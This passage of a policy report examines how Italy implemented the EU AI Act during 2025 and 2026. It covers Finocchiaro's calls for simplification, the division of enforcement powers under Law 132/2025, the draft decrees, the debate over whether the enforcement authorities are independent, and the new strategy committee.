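Under a clause in the bill (no. 1146-B, Senato della Repubblica), the law creates no new obligations beyond those in the AI Act. This weakens the charge that Italy was adding burdens, but not the charge of duplication. Finocchiaro doesn't discuss the Commission's opinion or either scholar's objections in her article, though her concern in 2022 about a patchwork of national rules would have been a good reason to do so.

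### Simplifying European law

Finocchiaro's calls for simplification became more frequent in 2025. Studio Legale Finocchiaro lists an article of 4 April 2025 whose title says Europe has a duty to simplify on AI. Its later list of her work, *Giusella Finocchiaro*, adds a December piece on Europe's need for strategy and vision in lawmaking.

She gave her reasons at more length in May 2026, when she reviewed the EU's attempt to simplify its digital laws. The European Commission had proposed two "omnibus" regulations on 19 November 2025, one amending the AI Act and the other amending the GDPR and several other laws on data and cybersecurity. Finocchiaro (2026), in *Ridurre le norme non equivale a indebolire i diritti*, thought both fell well short and wrote that the mountain had given birth to a mouse. The negotiated text on AI contained only adjustments, such as a ban on "nudification" (using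 AI to make fake nude images of people) and a new legal basis for correcting bias. She welcomed the other proposal's plans to gather many of the data rules into one text and let companies report security incidents in one place. But it left anonymisation, which is crucial for scientific research, to other rules.

She blamed two habits of mind. The first is confusing simplification with deregulation, which leads people to assume that fewer rules must mean weaker rights. She argued that rights depend on the quality and effectiveness of the rules, and that a disorderly mass of rules makes existing protections harder to understand and apply. The second is wanting a detailed rule for every situation. Lawyers are supposed to interpret general rules, but many would rather follow step-by-step instructions than risk judging for themselves. In her view, this had happened with accountability under the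 GDPR, which had got lost among recommendations, guidelines and codes.

The first argument is sound but incomplete, because she didn't name any rule she would repeal. Without examples, it is hard to tell whether her simplification would leave rights intact. The second is in tension with her concern for small firms, because start-ups may need instructions most, while a large company can pay lawyers to interpret a broad principle.

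### Her views and the strategy's

None of these works evaluates the 2024–2026 strategy. The only one that mentions a national AI strategy is Finocchiaro's article on the Italian law, where she notes that the Presidency of the Council will be responsible for it.

Finocchiaro and the strategy committee agreed that Europe had produced too many overlapping digital laws, and both worried about what compliance would cost small firms. They also supported sandboxes and thought that encouraging people to use AI mattered as well as controlling its risks. These opinions were common by then, and Finocchiaro cited the Draghi report on European competitiveness for the point about overlapping laws, so the agreement doesn't suggest that either influenced the other.

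The committee treated the AI Act as a source of simple, common rules and warned Italy against adding more. Finocchiaro thought the Act itself was too rigid and bureaucratic, but she welcomed some of Italy's additions. The committee wrote mostly about helping companies, whereas she wanted better remedies for people harmed by AI.

The committee relied on guidelines to make the law easier to follow, but Finocchiaro came to see guidelines as part of the difficulty, at least under the GDPR.

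## What Italian law and the next strategy committee did, 2025–2026

Parliament adopted neither of the strategy committee's main proposals on governance. The committee had wanted a single agency, separate from ACN, to apply the AI Act in Italy, and a Foundation for AI to carry out the strategy. Under Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, AgID and ACN share responsibility for applying the Act, and the Department for Digital Transformation has most of the responsibility for carrying out the strategy. In 2026 the government drafted decrees setting out the two agencies' powers in detail. It also appointed thirteen people, not including Finocchiaro, to help update the strategy.

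### Who enforces the AI Act

Article 20 of the law (*Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025) makes AgID the notifying authority, which accredits and monitors the outside bodies that check whether AI systems comply. ACN is the market surveillance authority, so it inspects the systems and imposes penalties. It is also Italy's single point of contact with the EU institutions. ACN promotes AI in relation to cybersecurity, and AgID promotes it in all other areas. The two agencies run the regulatory sandboxes together.

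Italy thus gave the proposed agency's stronger powers to ACN, which the committee had wanted to keep separate. The government's bill had named the two agencies since May 2024, so the strategy already conflicted with the government's plans when it was published that July.

The split should make it easier for companies to ask for advice, because AgID can advise them while ACN inspects. The separation isn't complete, though, since ACN also promotes some AI and helps run the sandboxes. Companies also don't get the single office the committee promised them.

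In June 2026, the Council of Ministers gave preliminary approval to a more detailed division of powers. The table draws on both the law and the explanatory report in the Italian government's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026).

| Authority | Role in Law 132/2025 | Detail in the draft decree |
|---|---|---|
| AgID | Notifying authority | Assesses and designates the certifying bodies, and checks that they still qualify |
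| ACN | Market surveillance authority | Covers all AI systems outside the special areas below |
| Bank of Italy | Market surveillance in finance | High-risk systems that judge whether people are creditworthy |
| IVASS, the insurance regulator | Market surveillance in finance | High-risk systems that assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance |
| Consob, the stock market regulator | Market surveillance in finance | No type of system assigned to it for now |
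| Garante, the data protection authority | Keeps its existing powers | Market surveillance of high-risk systems in policing, border control, justice and democratic processes |

The market surveillance authorities could demand information from companies, inspect them without notice and check how they test high-risk systems in real conditions. The AI Act currently lists two kinds of high-risk system in this part of finance, and the draft gives one to the Bank of Italy and the other to IVASS. Although Consob is also named as an authority, it seems to have nothing to supervise until the EU extends the list.

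AGCOM, the communications regulator, keeps its powers under the law, including its role as Italy's coordinator for the Digital Services Act. According to notes by a software trade association, AssoSoftware's *Audizione Lasorella Comm. riunite Trasporti e Attivita produttive* (2025), AGCOM's president, Giacomo Lasorella, told the Chamber in May 2025 that the bill let the financial regulators join discussions on their own subjects but did not mention AGCOM, and asked for it to be included. The final law doesn't give AGCOM or the Garante a place on the coordination committee, which consists of the heads of AgID, ACN and the Department for Digital Transformation. The Bank of Italy, Consob and IVASS attend when their own subjects come up. Article 20 doesn't mention AGCM, the competition authority.

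The draft decree does a little more than the strategy did to deal with disputes between regulators. AgID and the market surveillance authorities must sign agreements on sharing information and responding to serious incidents, and ACN must carry out joint checks with the regulators of products that contain AI. If ACN and a product regulator disagree about who is responsible, the Ministry of Enterprises calls a technical meeting. But the meeting can end without a decision, and this procedure wouldn't cover a dispute between ACN and the Garante.

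### Who writes and monitors the strategy

A prime ministerial decree created the 2023 committee, but Article 19 now sets out in law the procedure for preparing the strategy. The Department for Digital Transformation drafts and updates the strategy, and AgID and ACN must agree to it. The department also has to consult the enterprise minister on industrial policy, the university minister on research and higher education, and the defence minister on systems with both civilian and military uses. The Interministerial Committee for the Digital Transition, which ordered the last revision, must approve a strategy at least every two years.

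The article doesn't mention a committee of experts. The government can still appoint one, as it did in 2026, but legally the experts only help the department with its own document.

The government does not appear to have created the Foundation for AI. The law's chapter on the strategy and the national authorities doesn't include it and gives the Foundation's main tasks to other bodies. The department coordinates and monitors the strategy through AgID, with ACN's agreement on cybersecurity matters, and consults the three financial regulators. It must send the results to Parliament every year. This arrangement has the same weakness as the Foundation, because the department that writes the strategy also reports on whether it is working. The law doesn't require the panel of outside experts that the committee had proposed, so Parliament is the main check.

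The Chamber added a committee of ministers, set up under Article 19, to coordinate how the state directs the public and private bodies, including foundations, that it funds or supervises in AI and digital innovation. The ministers decide which bodies this covers, and the committee has no budget of its own. In the Senato della Repubblica's *Commissioni 8ª e 10ª riunite* (2025), a record of a July 2025 committee meeting, Alessio Butti, the undersecretary in charge of the strategy, said the addition would rationalise what foundations contribute to AI, especially their finances. The government apparently preferred to organise its existing foundations before paying for another.

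### How much of the strategy entered the law

On the day the law came into force, Butti claimed that much of the work of the strategy committee, whose experts he had appointed, had gone into the bill. He was speaking to Astorri in *Ora un campione italiano dell'intelligenza artificiale*, an interview in the newspaper Il Giornale. Alberto Barachini, the undersecretary for publishing, had said something similar about the information commission a year earlier.

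Parts of the law resemble the strategy. It requires public bodies to encourage small firms to use AI and to make good data easier to obtain, and it provides for sandboxes and yearly monitoring. Under article 3, the law adds no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act, which is probably the closest match to the committee's warning about over-regulation. But most of these ideas were common by then, and the AI Act already required sandboxes. The European Commission's objections to the bill could also explain article 3.

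The law leaves out the committee's more distinctive proposals on governance. It doesn't create a single agency or the Foundation, and its provisions on data don't set up the national registry of datasets and models. It also has rules on healthcare, the professions and the courts, which were not among the strategy's four areas. Based on the published texts, it would be fairer to say that the law adopted "some" of the strategy than "much" of it.

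Butti may have been thinking of advice the committee gave him privately. It had worked directly for him for about six months before the bill reached Parliament, so the published strategy alone doesn't rule this out. But he was speaking loosely in the interview. He also credited the law with a hierarchy of risks that belongs to the AI Act. He said the government had started before the EU institutions began their final negotiations on the Act, though the European Parliament had adopted its negotiating position in June 2023, four months before the decree that created the committee.

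In another interview, with Da Rold for the Panorama article *Butti*, he defended the law, arguing that AI needed boundaries and saying he was amused by critics who saw only red tape. His position was quite far from that of the strategy committee, which had worried about red tape.

### The dispute over independence

The Garante's objection of March 2024, that the AI Act required independent authorities, persisted. In October 2024 the opposition Democratic Party drafted a bill, *Istituzione dell'Autorità nazionale per l'intelligenza artificiale e le neurotecnologie* (Senato della Repubblica, 2024), to create a national authority for AI and neurotechnology. A civil society coalition published its own plan for an independent authority, *Motivazioni e Caratteristiche dell'Autorità Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (Hermes Center, 2025), and updated it in January 2025. The plan has sections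 on accountability, technical expertise and public participation.

The argument resumed on 17 September 2025, the day of the final Senate vote. According to the Senato della Repubblica's *342a Seduta pubblica* (2025), the opposition senator Marco Lombardo said that independent authorities should do the job, rather than agencies whose heads the government appoints. Antonio Nicita of the Democratic Party said his party had proposed an authority partly because the government's arrangement was too complicated to produce quick and effective decisions. The government's representative waived his right to reply, and the Senate approved article 20.

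Three weeks later, when Il Giornale asked why the government had picked these two agencies, Butti called it a political choice to use bodies within the prime minister's office that already had the right skills. AgID was bringing AI into public administration and ACN dealt with cybersecurity. He added that Spain had done something similar but had created a new agency for the purpose.

This is a reasonable argument about expertise and cost, but it doesn't address independence. Being part of the prime minister's office is exactly what the critics object to. The Spanish example also supports the strategy committee's position more than Butti's, since the committee had recommended a dedicated agency.

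Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. The critics think an agency under government direction can't do this. The government could reply that the Act is about how an authority makes its decisions and doesn't specify who must appoint its director. That reading is possible, but it would be more convincing if Italian law protected ACN from instructions in individual cases. Article 20 of the Italian law contains no such protection.

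The draft decree would partly meet the objection by having the Garante supervise the high-risk systems that the state uses in policing, border control and the courts. Independence matters a great deal in these areas because the government would otherwise be supervising itself. The explanatory report says this division follows the AI Act's own rules, so it probably isn't a concession to the critics. ACN would still supervise other systems that public bodies use, such as those used to decide who gets welfare benefits.

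Teresa Numerico, a philosopher of technology at Roma Tre University, repeated the objection when the Chamber's transport committee examined the draft in July 2026. In her submission, *Audizione informale commissione Trasporti sull'atto del Governo n. 421* (Numerico, 2026), she argued that AgID and ACN lacked the autonomy from the government that the Act required. She also thought that complicated procedures and a lack of money could slow them down and expose them to legal disputes.

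### The decrees of 2026

On 10 June 2026 the Council of Ministers approved two draft decrees, including the one on the authorities. Alfredo Mantovano, an undersecretary in the prime minister's office, said that Italy was the first nation with comprehensive national rules on AI (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*). The Consiglio dei Ministri (2026) said in its press release that the decrees completed the European rules without overlapping them, and that it had kept in constant contact with the European Commission.

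The first draft has 51 articles and also covers AI training in schools, universities, public offices and the professions. It uses an option in the AI Act to set lower maximum fines than the European ones, which fits the strategy committee's concern about costs for companies. But it would also bar employers from hiring, disciplining or dismissing someone solely on the basis of automated processing, and a dismissal that broke this rule would be void. Workers could ask a person to explain a decision and what part AI had played in it. Finocchiaro had complained that the AI Act gave people few remedies of this kind.

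The second draft, the Governo italiano's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026), deals with police use of AI and with civil and criminal liability. It would let the police use real-time facial recognition only for a few purposes, such as finding missing people or preventing a specific and serious threat. They would normally need prior permission from a judge, who could grant and extend it for up to fifteen days at a time.

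Both drafts then went to Parliament, which gives an opinion but doesn't vote on the text as it would on a bill. The Chamber received the second on 24 June, and the government sent the first to the Senate on 3 July. In his covering letter, the minister for relations with Parliament asked the committees to start at once, and they began work before the Garante, AgID and ACN had given their opinions on the decree, which concerns those bodies' powers.

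It is unclear whether the government had adopted either decree by December 2026. Article 16 of the law gave the government twelve months, until October 2026, to issue rules on the data and algorithms used to train AI, and the first draft has a chapter on that subject. The powers in the draft remain proposals until a final version is in force, but AgID and ACN already hold their basic roles under the law.

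### The committee for the 2026–2028 strategy

In February 2026, Butti asked the prime minister to suggest experts for the next strategy. He then asked for a representative from each of the three ministries that article 19 requires the department to consult. The defence minister replied on 5 May, and Butti signed the decree creating the committee the next day. The Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri lists thirteen members.

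| Member | Post or institution in the decree | On the 2023 committee? |
|---|---|---|
| Gianluigi Greco (coordinator) | None given | Yes |
| Rosita D'Angiolella | Department for Legal and Legislative Affairs, prime minister's office | No |
| Giorgio Maria Tosi Beleffi | Ministry of Enterprises | No |
| Valentina Cardinale | Ministry of Universities and Research | No |
| Barbara Caputo | Ministry of Defence | No |
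| Paolo Benanti | Pontifical Gregorian University | Yes |
| Marco Camisani Calzolari | Institutional communication | Yes |
| Giuliano Noci | Politecnico di Milano | Yes |
| Edoardo Carlo Raffiotta | University of Milan-Bicocca | Yes |
| Emilio Tosi | University of Milan-Bicocca | No |
| Andrea Orlandini | President of the Italian association for AI | No |
| Andrea Lenzi | President of the CNR, the national research council | No |
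| Rebecca Montanari | University of Bologna | No |

Five of the original fourteen members returned, and Greco is again the coordinator. The CNR kept a seat, which passed from its former president to the current one. The biggest change is that four members now come from ministries or the prime minister's office, so officials can raise objections while the text is still a draft.

The new committee has more legal expertise than the old one. Raffiotta, the constitutional lawyer, served on both. D'Angiolella comes from the government's legal department. Tosi is a professor and practising lawyer. The decree doesn't state his subject, but he has written mainly on private law and new technologies, which is close to Finocchiaro's field. Montanari comes from Finocchiaro's university.

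The committee's work is an official secret. Members and anyone else who attends a meeting must not use or disclose what they hear or the results of any study. Members and the secretariat must also sign a confidentiality agreement. The secretariat, which includes representatives of AgID and ACN, prepares the documents and sends meeting summaries to the politicians responsible.

The government can add or replace members whenever it thinks necessary, including because of a conflict of interest, so the membership list is certain only for May 2026. The committee must finish by 31 January 2027, though Butti can call it back after that. The secrecy rule makes it hard to know how far the committee had got by December 2026, or whether a draft of the new strategy existed.
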